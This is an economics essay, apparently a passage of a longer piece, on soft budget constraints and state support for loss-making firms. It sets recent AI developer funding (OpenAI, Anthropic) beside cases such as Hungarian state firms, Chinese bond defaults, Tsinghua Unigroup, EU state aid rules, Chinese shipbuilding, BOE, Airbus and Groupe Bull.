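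Donated shares would bring a developer no cash, so they would not cover its losses. But they would make it state-backed, and officials would find it harder to close a company that had been expected to provide households with a promised income. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares. If it did the same for AI developers, the contrast between American private money and Chinese state money would become much less clear.

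### When investors change their minds

In September 2026, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that some investors had reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates among those leading the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), from the investment news site HedgeCo.Net. Reports in early December described the same cut and added that OpenAI was still trying to fill the round and had given investors more time. It had also postponed its public share offering to the first half of 2027.

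OpenAI's results may explain some of the reluctance. In October it put its annualised revenue, a year's revenue at the current rate, at about $50 billion. Landymore notes that this was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. But the wider market had also weakened. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had fallen 13% from its October peak by the time Anthropic sold its shares, and several technology companies had withdrawn plans to go public. Over the summer, investors had expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion, but by early December its market value was $1.4 trillion.

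Private investors' tolerance for losses thus changed noticeably in about three months, even though the technology had not failed. Anthropic still received orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, although investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. Investors seem to have been choosing between developers more than abandoning AI. A hard budget constraint should work this way, and a government with one national champion would struggle to copy it.

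A developer can still raise money at a lower valuation. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI has to sell 1.6% of itself. If its valuation fell by 80%, to $250 billion, it would have to sell 8%. Its owners would hate this, but the company could still pay for its computers. Funding stops when investors refuse to buy at any price the owners will accept.

Private investors could stop funding losses suddenly, because each investor depends on later ones. Suppose a developer needs four more annual rounds before it becomes profitable, and its shares will be worthless if any round fails. If investors give each round a 95% chance of success, they should put the developer's chance of reaching profit at 81%. If they lower their estimate to 80% per round, that chance falls to 41%, and the shares are worth about half as much to them. Investors who see others refuse then have a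 good reason to refuse as well. A government that can pay for all four years from taxes doesn't depend on later investors.

OpenAI does need later investors. In July it forecast that its free cash flow would total −$278 billion from 2026 to 2030. It started 2026 with almost $25 billion in cash, and its two funding rounds have brought commitments of about $133 billion. Even if it receives all the committed money, it will need another $120 billion by 2030. It could borrow some of this, or reduce the amount by spending less on research.

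A real stop would therefore involve more than one failed funding round. Lenders would refuse to renew loans, suppliers would demand payment in advance, and developers would cancel leases and training runs for new models. Large technology companies would also cut their capital expenditure sharply. HedgeCo.Net reported that in late October several of them announced capital expenditure or forecasts below analysts' expectations, but spending less than expected is very different from stopping.

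The sources of private money could also fail together. If OpenAI could not pay for computing power, Microsoft would lose revenue and its OpenAI shares would fall in value. Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have less cash to invest in other customers. Independent developers would probably run out of money first, while Google could use its advertising profits to continue on a smaller budget. A state-backed developer that outlasted OpenAI might still have to compete with Google, which could hire OpenAI's researchers and take over its data centres.

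## How long governments go on covering losses

The three views differ on whether governments keep covering losses, whether their payments have displaced private rivals, and whether state funding for AI is large and lasting enough to displace them too. Past rescues give mixed evidence on the first question. Hungary kept almost every loss-making state firm going for years, while Chinese authorities have closed thousands of state firms and let some well-known ones default. Many of those firms' mines and chip factories kept operating under new owners, so a government can abandon a company without giving up its production.

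### Measuring softness

Researchers look for soft budget constraints by adding up subsidies, unpaid taxes and loans to firms that can't service their debts. They also ask managers how much help they expect, as in the Mongolian survey, and count how many firms survive year after year of losses. If a firm sells bonds, the interest rate can also indicate whether investors expect the government to rescue it.

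Any one of these measures can mislead, because supporters switch from one channel to another. Suppose a firm loses $100 million every year and the government always makes sure that someone covers the loss.

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Unpaid taxes | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| New loans from a state bank | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Total support | 100 | 100 | 100 |

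The firm's managers would have noticed no change in its budget constraint by the third year, but a researcher who counted only subsidies would conclude that it had hardened, and one who counted only bank loans would conclude that it had softened.

Governments also invent new ways to cover losses. In March 2021 Jizhong Energy, a coal company backed by the Chinese province of Hebei, was short of money for payments on two bonds. A bondholder quoted in Caixin's *Another State-Backed Coal Firm Misses Bond Payments* (2021) said the province had helped Jizhong get money from a fund that protects the credit of state-owned enterprises. The help came too late for Jizhong to pay everything on time. *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish version of Kornai's 2014 essay, lists debt cancellation and changes in tax law as other ways to cover losses.

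A subsidy is easier to hide than a firm's survival, but a firm that survives its losses may be drawing on its own reserves rather than on state support. The most convincing studies therefore add up all the support, compare it with the losses, and check which firms closed.

### Hungary from 1975 to 1980

Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, examined the accounts of all Hungarian state-owned firms, of which there were 1,636 in 1980. They calculated each firm's "original" profit, meaning its profit before that year's taxes and subsidies, and then put the taxes and subsidies back in stages. In 1980 subsidies came to 109% of the firms' total original profit, and taxes to 128%.

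| Hungarian state-owned firms, 1980 | Before redistribution | In the official balance sheet | After all redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share making a loss | 24.02% | 2.32% | 0.18% |
| Number earning more than 30% on their assets | 168 | 68 | 8 |

Redistribution reduced the number of firms losing money from nearly 400 to about three. The state also took most of the profit from the best firms, so the correlation between profitability before and after redistribution was only 0.22, and about zero in industry. In state agriculture it was 0.73. Kornai and Matits suggest that state farms behaved more like the cooperatives and private plots around them, where people cared about profit.

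Without redistribution, more than a fifth of the firms would have made persistent losses. Yet over the five years the authorities closed or merged only 6.5 firms for every 100 that survived, and most of the firms that disappeared were not the weakest. In light industry, original profitability had averaged 21.5% among the firms that disappeared after 1978, compared with 8.8% among the survivors. Officials closed these more profitable firms for administrative reasons. Past profits also had almost no bearing on investment, and even the worst loss-makers invested nearly as much as profitable firms.

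Kornai and Matits's figures are strong evidence that losses seldom led to closure, but weaker evidence of waste. Officials controlled many prices, so a well-run firm could lose money because its price was too low, and a subsidy might then offset the effect of the price control. Kornai and Matits say that original profit does not measure efficiency.

At that rate of closure, half of the firms would still have existed after about 55 years, but the socialist system ended within ten years of the last accounts in the study. A long record of rescues can therefore be a poor guide to how long rescues will continue, because all the firms depend on the same government for support.

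### Implicit guarantees in China

In China, much of the support for state-owned firms is now an implicit guarantee. Lenders believe a local government will repay a firm's debts, even though it has not formally promised to. MacroPolo's *Guaranteed Government Bailouts* (2020) explains that local state firms can therefore borrow at artificially low interest rates.

State-owned firms issue more than 80% of Chinese bonds (Li and Zhang, 2024, *The Implicit Government Guarantee as a Spillover Channel*). But private firms made up more than 80% of the issuers that defaulted on public bonds between 2014 and March 2023, and accounted for more than 80% of the money in default (Li and Zhong, 2023, *违约债券处置回收知多少*). If both shares were exactly 80%, private bonds would have defaulted 16 times as often as state ones. This comparison is rough because the two studies count slightly different sets of bonds. Private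 issuers also included many indebted property developers, so rescues cannot explain the whole gap.

The central government has tried repeatedly to end expectations of a bailout. In 2017 it prohibited local governments from guaranteeing the debts of the companies they use to finance infrastructure, and in a 2021 circular it wrote of breaking the "illusion" of a bailout. Li and Zhang conclude that investors still believe in the guarantee. This is the commitment problem in practice, since lenders have seen local governments pay before and know that a default would hurt local jobs and officials' careers.

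### The Yongcheng default

On 10 November 2020 Yongcheng Coal, one of the largest state-owned firms in Henan province, failed to repay a 1 billion yuan bond. The bond had the top credit rating, AAA, and the company had reported more than 47 billion yuan in cash. Caixin's *Default by Henan Coal Mining Company Sends Tremors Across China* (2020) reports that Henan had also rescued Yongcheng's parent company a few months earlier. Some institutions bought the bond on the day it defaulted.

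Li and Zhang use the default to study how investors judge a government's willingness to pay. In their model, a government rescues a firm only if it wants to and the firm can be saved, but investors see only whether a rescue happens. When a government lets a firm fail, investors therefore learn more about its willingness if the firm could easily have been saved. Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that the government is generous and would want to rescue 95% of failing firms, and a 20% chance that it is strict and would want to rescue only half. On average, they expect it to want a rescue 86% of the time. They should lower this estimate to 63% if it abandons a firm it could easily have saved, but only to 83% if they thought there was an even chance that the firm could be saved.

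Yongcheng had looked easy to save. In the weeks after it defaulted, the extra interest that investors demanded on state firms' bonds rose by about 0.5 percentage points more in provinces with weak finances than in those with strong ones, and the gap kept widening for several months. Within a month of the default, issuers across China had postponed or cancelled 143 bond sales worth more than 110 billion yuan. Li and Zhang estimate that the default reduced the value of bonds from weaker provinces by 89 billion yuan, or 89 times the missed payment.

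Li and Zhang found no such divergence after an earlier default by a firm owned by the central government, which supports their view that investors were judging local governments. The evidence is limited because most Chinese bonds rarely trade. Yongcheng's accounts also made it look healthier than it was. In 2021 regulators found that it had inflated them by $13.3 billion, according to a headline in Caixin's *Company Index*. But prices did not diverge again when the fraud became public, so Li and Zhang doubt that the fraud explains the original reaction.

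Yongcheng's bondholders lost less than the panic suggested. Caixin's *Yongcheng Coal Gets 9-Month Reprieve to Repay Defaulted Bonds* (2020) reports that they accepted half of their principal at once and a 270-day delay for the rest. The company did not have to close its mines, and it was lucky that coal prices were high. S&P Global China Ratings' *高煤价是否已改善煤炭企业财务风险？* (2021) calculates that 24 coal companies took in 195 billion yuan from their operations in the first half of 2021 but reduced their debts by only 1.4%. Kokel's *Strategic Consolidation* (2026) reports that Henan approved merging Yongcheng's parent into another of the province's state-owned groups in September 2025.

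The refusal in Henan was evidently not national policy, since some officials responded to the default by promising more support. The South China Morning Post reports that one official told financial institutions that the heads of provincial state firms "are never allowed to have such ideas" as not paying.

### Closing the company and keeping the work

China withdrew support on a far larger scale in the late 1990s, under the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small". The government closed, sold or merged tens of thousands of smaller state firms, and tens of millions of workers lost their jobs. Many of the smaller firms carried on under private owners, while the state kept the large ones. The public also bore much of the financial loss, as the government moved about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans from the large state banks to new state-owned companies in 1999 and 2000. Fear of unemployment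 had helped keep the smaller firms alive, but it did not protect them once the government decided it could not support them all.

Tsinghua Unigroup shows how a government can treat a company it considers strategically important. Yole Group's *Tsinghua Unigroup restructuring receives go-ahead from court* describes it as China's former national champion in semiconductors, 51% owned by Tsinghua University. Unigroup had also expanded into finance, energy and education. Caixin's *Rescuing China's Would-Be Chipmaking Champion* (2021) reports that it had 296.6 billion yuan of assets and 202.9 billion of liabilities in June 2020, so it looked solvent. Five months later it was short of cash, and in July 2021 a court-ordered restructuring began.

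A group led by JAC Capital, a state-backed semiconductor fund, offered 60 billion yuan for Unigroup and beat a group led by the e-commerce company Alibaba. According to the South China Morning Post, people regarded the rescue as a matter of national security. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (2022) reports that the winning group's investment company owned all of Unigroup by July 2022, so Tsinghua University had lost its stake. Under the reorganization plan, a state-owned investment group in Hubei province would take over Yangtze Memory Technologies, a memory-chip maker that Unigroup had backed.

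Tsinghua Unigroup's creditors received $8.94 billion in cash and exchanged some of their debt for shares, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Tsinghua Unigroup completes debt restructuring, ownership change*. Foreign holders of another $2 billion of bonds waited until July 2026 to get back 94% of their principal in cash, according to White & Case, the law firm that advised the liquidators. If these investors could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, that payment was equivalent to receiving about 71% of their principal in November 2020, when trading in the bonds stopped.

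Creditors often do much worse when the state steps in. In April 2026, creditors of Shanshan, a private maker of battery materials, approved a plan that gave control to a state-owned group. Caixin's *State Bailout Ends Shanshan's $6 Billion Debt Crisis After Family Feud* (2026) puts their cash recovery at 2.3%. Li and Zhong found an average recovery of about 20% on defaulted Chinese bonds, with higher rates in mining and metals because some local state firms had repaid. Newspapers may call both the Unigroup and Shanshan rescues bailouts, even though the lenders fared very differently.

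A rescue need not benefit the people who owned or ran the company. Guriev notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments dismissed the chief executives and wiped out the shareholders of many firms they rescued. A government that did this to an AI developer could preserve its data centres and models without giving managers reason to think failure is safe for them. The interruption might still set the developer back. Unigroup's court proceedings took about a year, and an AI developer's best researchers could leave for a competitor much sooner.

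Gulf governments have also cut projects they had promoted heavily. Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, wrote down the value of its giant construction projects by about 12% in 2024, to $56 billion. In 2025 Saudi Arabia scaled back The Line, a planned desert city, after work had begun. The fund bore the loss, and contractors lost work they had expected. Construction itself shrank because no other owner wanted to build a city there. But the fund may have been freeing money for other priorities, so the cuts do not show that it would treat an AI developer the same way.

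### Europe's limits on repeated rescues

European Union law lets an outside body, the European Commission, forbid rescues, which is meant to make governments' refusals believable. Under the Commission's 2014 guidelines, a government may lend to a failing company outside the financial sector for about six months while the company prepares a plan. Longer support requires a plan to make the company viable, and a large company or its investors must normally pay at least half the cost. A company that has received such aid normally cannot have more for ten years, a principle officials call "one time, last time". The Commission can order a government to recover illegal aid with interest, so a second rescue may achieve nothing.

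The rule has closed companies. In January 2015 the Commission ordered Cyprus to recover more than €65 million from Cyprus Airways, which stopped flying at once. In November that year it ordered Estonia to recover about €85 million from Estonian Air, which also closed. But Estonia had a new state-owned airline ready to take over routes, so the state stayed in the business despite losing its money.

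A bigger weakness of EU state aid control is delay, as Alitalia's case shows. Italy lent the airline €900 million in 2017 and another €400 million in 2019, but the European Commission did not find the loans illegal until 2021 and 2023, respectively. Alitalia kept flying until October 2021, four years after the first loan, when a new state-owned company, ITA, took over part of its business. The Commission decided that ITA was different enough from Alitalia that it did not have to repay the 2017 loan.

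The Commission can also make exceptions in a crisis, and it let governments give airlines very large amounts of support during the pandemic. The rules seem to have made repeated rescues riskier and somewhat rarer, but they don't seem to stop a determined government that can act faster than the Commission or move the business into a new company.

EU state aid rules might restrain support for an AI developer even less. A government investment does not count as aid if a private investor would have accepted the same terms. If a state fund bought shares alongside private investors at the same price, a European government could argue that it was investing rather than rescuing the company. That argument would fail once private investors had left, when a rescue would matter most.

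### What predicts continued payment

The state of the public finances is the best-supported predictor of how long a government will cover losses. Italy hardened its state firms' budgets when its deficit became too large, and Chinese investors lost the most confidence in firms that depended on provinces with weak finances. But governments can keep covering losses until very late. The Soviet deficit rose from nothing to 30% of national income before the system collapsed, and Guriev blames soft budgets in defence, energy and agriculture for much of this. He argues that when the state owns both the lenders and the borrowers, no private owner can absorb the losses.

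The size of one payment matters less to a government than the total of those that may follow. Henan's government could presumably have found the 1 billion yuan to repay Yongcheng's first bond. But Yongcheng also wanted to postpone 13 other debts, and its parent had spent billions over a decade on loss-making chemical plants. Repaying the first bond would have encouraged other creditors to expect repayment too.

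If a state-backed AI developer burned $45 billion in cash in a year, as OpenAI expects to in 2026, covering it would take roughly 1% of the Chinese government's budgeted spending for 2025, but about 13% of Saudi Arabia's. China could afford such a company for many years if it wanted to. Saudi Arabia would have to give up other spending, and probably more of it if the oil price fell.

Concern about jobs can delay a closure, particularly when the jobs are concentrated in one place, but the Chinese layoffs show that it does not guarantee continued support. It would probably protect an AI developer less than a coal company, because a developer employs few people for the money it spends. Prestige and security should protect a developer more. However, the Unigroup case suggests that these two concerns protect an activity better than the company carrying it out, at least when someone else can take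 over the work. A developer whose staff and models could easily move to another national laboratory would therefore be less safe than one that could not be replaced.

A rescue is usually harder to arrange when more parties have to pay for it, as Dewatripont and Maskin's model predicts, but the company does not always close. More than a thousand creditors voted for Unigroup's restructuring, according to the South China Morning Post, and the business survived. Involving several payers did, however, spread the losses and prevent the old owners from keeping control.

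These predictors come from a handful of cases that differ in many ways, so nobody can say how much weight each deserves. Kornai and Matits tested whether Hungarian officials favoured large firms, priority industries or managers with good connections, but their results were inconclusive. The only clear pattern they found was that the less a firm earned, the more it received. A period of hard budget constraints also may not last. Kornai thought decision-makers are careful while they remember a disaster and begin to overspend again once the memory fades.

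### What would settle the question for an AI developer

A government's response when its developer exceeds the agreed budget would help show whether the budget constraint is soft. Suppose a government promises $5 billion a year for three years, but the developer spends $9 billion a year. The government may have been surprised if it covers the extra $4 billion once, but if it does so every year without replacing the managers or reducing their plans, the constraint is probably soft. Researchers would have to count every form of support, including free computing time and government contracts at inflated prices.

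To tell whether a developer is counting on the state to cover its losses, researchers would need evidence of what its managers expected. A developer that signs a ten-year lease on a data centre with only two years of funding may be counting on the state, but private developers also sign commitments they cannot yet pay for. Internal budgets would be more informative, especially if they included government money that nobody had formally promised. So would a comparison of the interest rates that lenders charge state-backed and private developers with similar revenue, cash and debts.

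A government would reveal most about its willingness to keep covering losses if it let a promising developer fail over a modest bill it could easily pay. Closing a developer with hopeless technology and ruinous debts would reveal little about how it would treat a better one. Letting the promising developer fail would give managers elsewhere good reason to plan more cautiously. But if the same researchers were training models for another state-owned company a few months later, private rivals would still face the competitor they had hoped to outlast.

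## What happened in industries where state-backed firms ran losses against private rivals

State-backed firms won large shares of the world markets for ships, display panels and airliners, but the French computer maker Groupe Bull fell behind despite repeated rescues. Few of the private rivals that left these industries had simply run out of money. Several left because they could earn more by investing elsewhere.

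### Chinese shipbuilding

Around 2000, Chinese yards built less than 10% of the world's ships. The national plan for 2006–2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry. Central and provincial governments then offered yards cheap coastal land, low-interest loans, subsidised steel and credit for their customers. By 2009 China was building more than either Japan or South Korea.

No government published the cost of these shipbuilding subsidies. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated it from the behaviour of 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards between 1998 and 2014. A yard normally takes orders until one more ship would cost as much as it earns. If a yard would have built four ships at a certain price in 2005 but builds six at that price in 2007, with the same equipment and the same price of steel, its costs must have fallen. Barwick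 and colleagues attribute the fall to subsidies. They used similar reasoning to estimate the subsidies for investing and for opening new yards. The method could mistake other savings for subsidies, but the estimates of production costs changed little when the researchers allowed for a trend over time or left out the newest yards.

Chinese shipyards received an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in state support from 2006 to 2013, equal to 46% of their revenue. About 431 billion helped new yards open, 156 billion lowered the cost of building ships and 37 billion lowered the cost of investment. This support raised China's share of the world market from 29% to 42%. Only 30% of the extra Chinese output added to the world's supply of ships, and the rest replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. Those yards lost 144 billion yuan in profit, almost as much as the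 153 billion that Chinese yards gained before the costs of investment and entry.

Yet few of the foreign yards closed, and those that did accounted for only 1.6% of world production. South Korean state banks rescued Daewoo Shipbuilding, one of the largest yards, in 2015 and 2017, so not all of the survivors relied on private money alone.

Barwick and colleagues also simulated the industry up to 2050 under different policies to estimate how much each would add to the yards' lifetime profits.

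| Policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| All three kinds of subsidy, as in practice | 18 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production and investment subsidies in the 2006–2008 boom | 38 |
| Production and investment subsidies in the 2009–2013 slump | 70 |
| Production and investment subsidies from 2014, for every yard | 37 |
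| Production and investment subsidies from 2014, for the 56 most profitable yards | 71 |

Every figure is below 100, so even the better policies cost the state more than the yards gained from them. Entry subsidies did badly because they attracted small, high-cost firms. From 2006 to 2013, 143 yards opened, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies. Production and investment subsidies then kept many of the weak firms in business, so combining the subsidies did worse than using any one of them alone. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

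Subsidies work better in a slump, when shipyards have idle docks and can expand cheaply, and when fewer weak firms want to enter. The Chinese government instead paid out 90% of the money during the boom, by the end of 2008. It later published a "White List" of yards that would get priority for support. Barwick and colleagues could study 56 of the listed yards, and only 31 of those were among the 56 they would have chosen. The official list favoured state-owned yards.

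In the simulation, subsidies with a fixed end date returned 55 yuan for every 100 spent, compared with 47 for permanent ones. The return rose to 75 if the fixed-term subsidies went only to efficient shipyards. The best duration was three to five years. But the simulation assumes that every shipyard believes the subsidies will end on schedule, and a government with a commitment problem could not count on that.

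China may have had reasons to subsidize its shipyards beyond their profits. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the larger world fleet cut freight rates by about 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion. Nobody has calculated the benefit to China, but it must be much smaller than the increase in trade because the goods also cost money to make. Warship production rose severalfold at state-owned yards that also build commercial ships, although there is too little data to show that the subsidies caused this.

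### Display panels

In 2003 BOE, a Beijing electronics company, bought a South Korean maker of liquid-crystal displays (LCDs), the flat panels used in most televisions and monitors. The state-owned China Development Bank and the Beijing city government then assembled nine banks to lend BOE $740 million for a new plant, according to Cliffipedia's *BOE Technology*.

Panel prices soon fell. *China's BOE Tech slips into the red in second quarter* (Business Recorder, 2005) reports that BOE lost 538 million yuan in three months and expected a fifth quarterly loss in a row. *Chapter 4 Government's Role in Industrialization*, missruima's notes on a book by the economist Lan Xiaohuan, explains how the company survived. The banks agreed to wait for their money, although the smallest refused for a long time. Beijing had also lent 2.8 billion yuan through a separate entity, and this loan later became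 shares. This resembles refinancing in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, since the plant already existed and closing it would probably have recovered little. BOE made a profit of 420.5 million yuan in the third quarter of 2007, after losing 883.5 million a year earlier, according to Taipei Times (2007).

The long negotiation with the banks led BOE to raise money later by selling shares, which it would not have to repay. It tried to arrange new plants in Shenzhen and Shanghai, but both cities preferred an offer from Japan's Sharp, which then withdrew. When the 2008 financial crisis pushed BOE back into heavy losses, most local governments thought backing it was too risky. Hefei, a poorer inland city that made a quarter of China's televisions, was willing to take the risk.

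*A Tale of Three Cities* (Chen, 2026) describes the deal from interviews with local officials. BOE's plant in Hefei needed at least 17.5 billion yuan, more than the city's own yearly revenue of 16 billion. Hefei bought 6 billion yuan of shares and left management and technology to BOE. BOE also sold 12 billion yuan of shares to ten investors, according to Shanghai Daily's *BOE sells shares to fund LCD production*, so private buyers shared the risk. The plant reached mass production within two years. Hefei later sold its shares and used the same method for two larger plants.

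BOE was expanding during a slump, as Barwick and colleagues would have recommended for shipyards. China Daily reported in June 2009 that most of the world's major panel makers had made huge losses, while BOE was planning another plant, in Beijing, for about 30 billion yuan.

Local governments also bore much of the loss while new plants were starting up. Yicai Global's *China's BOE to Spend Almost USD1 Billion to Hike Stake* describes a Hefei plant that lost 2.7 billion yuan in nine months. BOE owned 8.33% of it, so its share of the loss was about 225 million yuan, and a fund under the local government bore most of the rest. BOE then agreed to raise its stake to 36.67%. Under such agreements, the government gradually sells its stake once a plant is running smoothly.

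It is unclear whether the governments got their money back. Beijing sold its converted shares at a substantial profit. Chen reports an estimate that Hefei made at least 14 billion yuan, and says the city invested more than 100 billion in the three plants. If both figures are right, Hefei gained about 14% over several years, which is modest for such a risk. The return was higher if the 100 billion includes money from other investors.

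Governments also gave BOE support without receiving shares. Ezell (2024), in *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?*, puts government subsidies to BOE at $3.9 billion from 2010 to 2021. Fuzhou reportedly waived repayment of a 6.3 billion yuan loan to BOE. Display Daily's *BOE Exempt from Repaying $984 Million Loan* calls the report unconfirmed but says BOE had met the conditions for turning the loan into a subsidy. If so, Fuzhou was following terms agreed in advance rather than rescuing BOE.

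Private rivals retreated as China's share of LCD production rose from nothing in 2004 to 72% in 2024, according to Ezell. South Korea's share fell from 36% to 4% over the same period, Japan's from 22% to 4%, and that of Taiwanese companies from 38% to 22%. Samsung sold its Suzhou LCD plant in 2020 to CSOT, the panel business of the Chinese company TCL. LG sold its Guangzhou plant to CSOT in 2025 and so left the market for large LCD panels. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Display sells Chinese LCD factory for 2.2 trillion KRW* puts the price at about $1.5 billion.

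Neither LG nor Samsung was out of money. According to The Korea Times (2024), LCDs had caused most of LG's accumulated losses, but the Guangzhou business was profitable when LG sold it. TechNode's *LG Display transfers 8.5-gen LCD plant in Guangzhou to TCL CSOT* (2025) gives the business's 2023 net profit as more than 1.1 billion yuan. LG and Samsung wanted to concentrate on organic light-emitting diode (OLED) screens, a newer technology with better picture quality. Although their Chinese rivals were subsidised, the two companies had not always competed fairly themselves. Missruima notes that South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese manufacturers had colluded on LCD prices, for which American authorities alone fined them $1.3 billion.

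Moving to OLED gave Korean companies only a few years' relief. Their share of that market fell from 96% in 2014 to 45% in 2024, as Chinese companies also spent heavily on OLED. Some of these Chinese companies have also needed rescues. Visionox lost $225 million in the first nine months of 2025 while building a $7.5 billion plant. That November, Hefei's investment company agreed to invest $412 million and take control, according to OLED-Info's *The goverment of Hefei invests $412 million in Visionox*.

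### Airbus

French and German manufacturers founded Airbus in 1970 with their governments' backing, when American companies made most Western airliners. British and Spanish companies joined later. The governments paid for much of each new model through launch aid, a loan that the manufacturer repays from a levy on every aircraft it delivers.

If the governments lend $3 billion for a model and collect $5 million per aircraft, they recover the loan, without interest, after 600 deliveries. If airlines buy only 300, the governments lose half their money and the manufacturer owes nothing more. A private lender would have charged much more than the governments did for taking this risk.

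Launch aid from European governments covered most of the development cost of Airbus's early models. In 1992 the European Community and the United States agreed to limit this aid to a third of a new model's development cost, with repayment within 17 years. A loan on fixed terms is planned spending rather than a soft budget constraint, but the governments also covered losses they had not planned for. When the dollar fell in the late 1980s, West Germany promised to compensate its Airbus partner for exchange-rate losses.

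Early losses matter in aircraft manufacturing because workers get faster with practice. By a common rule of thumb, each doubling of total output cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. If the first aircraft takes a million hours of work, the 64th takes about 262,000. A manufacturer that can afford to sell the first few dozen at a loss therefore becomes a much stronger competitor.

Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making airliners, after losing about $2.5 billion on its TriStar. Airbus had taken some of the orders Lockheed might have won, but so had McDonnell Douglas, which had launched the very similar DC-10 at about the same time. The two American companies divided a market that was probably big enough for only one. Lockheed had itself needed government help in 1971, when the United States guaranteed $250 million of its loans after the bankruptcy of its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, delayed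 the TriStar. McDonnell Douglas lasted until 1997, when it merged with Boeing. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing.

The United States and Europe still disagree about how much of this the aid explains. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004 and put the subsidised finance at $18 billion. The WTO found that Airbus could not have launched the same aircraft at the same times without it. European governments replied that Boeing had long benefited from tax breaks and public research contracts, and the WTO found that some of this support broke the rules as well. It allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and Europe to impose them on about $4 billion of American goods. These rulings strongly suggest that the aid mattered, but nobody can know whether a smaller Airbus would have emerged later without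 it.

The governments that lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft recovered it on some models and not on others. Airlines bought thousands of A320s, enough to repay the loans for that model. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after about 250 deliveries, far too few to repay the loans for it in full.

### Groupe Bull

France nationalised Bull in 1982 as a national competitor to IBM. Bull depended heavily on large computers of its own design, just as customers began switching to personal computers and to machines that ran standard software.

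The French state covered Bull's losses in instalments. By 1992 it had injected 4 billion francs (€609 million). In February 1993 it advanced another 2.5 billion francs, although Bull had no final restructuring plan (European Commission, 1994). That December the government and the state-owned France Telecom decided to add 8.6 billion francs. In January 1994 the European Commission ordered France to suspend payment, but in October it approved the whole package with conditions.

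Bull was in trouble again by 2001, and the state lent it €450 million, to be repaid by June 2003. When Bull missed the deadline, the Commission took France to court. The government then proposed to give Bull €517 million, enough to repay the loan with interest. A news brief, *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY*, called this a "virtual transaction" because the money would go straight back to the state. The plan took effect in January 2005, after the ten-year ban on further restructuring aid had expired, so the "one time, last time" rule delayed the next rescue but did not prevent it.

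In return, Bull had to give the state 23.5% of its pre-tax profits for eight years, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises aid to Bull group* (2004). To recover €517 million, the state would have needed Bull to average €275 million a year in pre-tax profits. In 2014 the French company Atos bought all of Bull for about €620 million, which suggests its profits were much lower. The rescues from the early 1990s to 2004 totalled about €2.8 billion, unadjusted for inflation.

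Bull outlasted several private American rivals. Wang Laboratories filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and Compaq bought Digital Equipment in 1998. But the rivals' customers mostly moved to cheaper, standard machines from other companies, so Bull gained little from surviving.

France bought Bull back in March 2026, becoming its sole shareholder. Atos Group (2026) presented the purchase as a commitment to keeping French capabilities in supercomputing and AI. Reuters' *Europe expands AI computing network* reports that Bull has a €390 million order for an AI supercomputer that will use chips from the American company AMD and storage from IBM.

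### Subsidies to large manufacturers in general

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks government support to 525 of the world's largest industrial firms. They received $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of their revenue, the highest level since the financial crisis (OECD, 2026). Between 2005 and 2024, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support as firms in OECD countries. Firms in which a state held more than 25% also received substantially more than private ones, especially through grants and loans at lower interest rates than their finances would justify.

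The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) examined 482 of these firms from 2005 to 2022. When a firm's subsidies exceeded its competitors' average by an extra 1% of revenue, it gained between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points of market share that year. This is large, because the typical firm's share moved by about 0.12 points a year. In a later calculation, the OECD attributed 22% of growing firms' gains in market share to subsidies, and 59% of Chinese firms' gains.

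Subsidies did not make firms more productive or more profitable. The OECD thinks subsidized firms probably gained market share by charging less or by discouraging competitors from investing. The OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry* supports this explanation with evidence that steelmakers with large grants and cheap loans gained share even when they were less productive than others, and that their rivals tended to invest less. Tax concessions generally had positive effects, while cheap loans did more harm outside China, possibly because governments elsewhere use them to help companies already in distress.

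These results mostly compare subsidies with performance in the same year, so they could miss benefits that take a decade to appear, as they did at Airbus. The 2025 study also left out shares that governments bought on generous terms, which was mainly how Hefei funded BOE. Researchers at CF40, a Chinese think tank, reject the OECD's account of Chinese industry, and Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* presents their case. But the finding that subsidies raise sales more reliably than they raise efficiency is consistent with the shipbuilding study, which used a quite different method.

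### What separated success from failure

| | Chinese ships | BOE | Airbus | Bull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Central and provincial governments | Beijing, Hefei and other cities; state banks | France, Germany, Britain, Spain | France |
| How much | $91 billion | $3.9 billion in subsidies, plus loans and shares | $18 billion, by the American count | About €2.8 billion |
| For how long | 2006–2013, and less generously since | About 20 years | Since about 1970, model by model | Early 1990s to 2004 |
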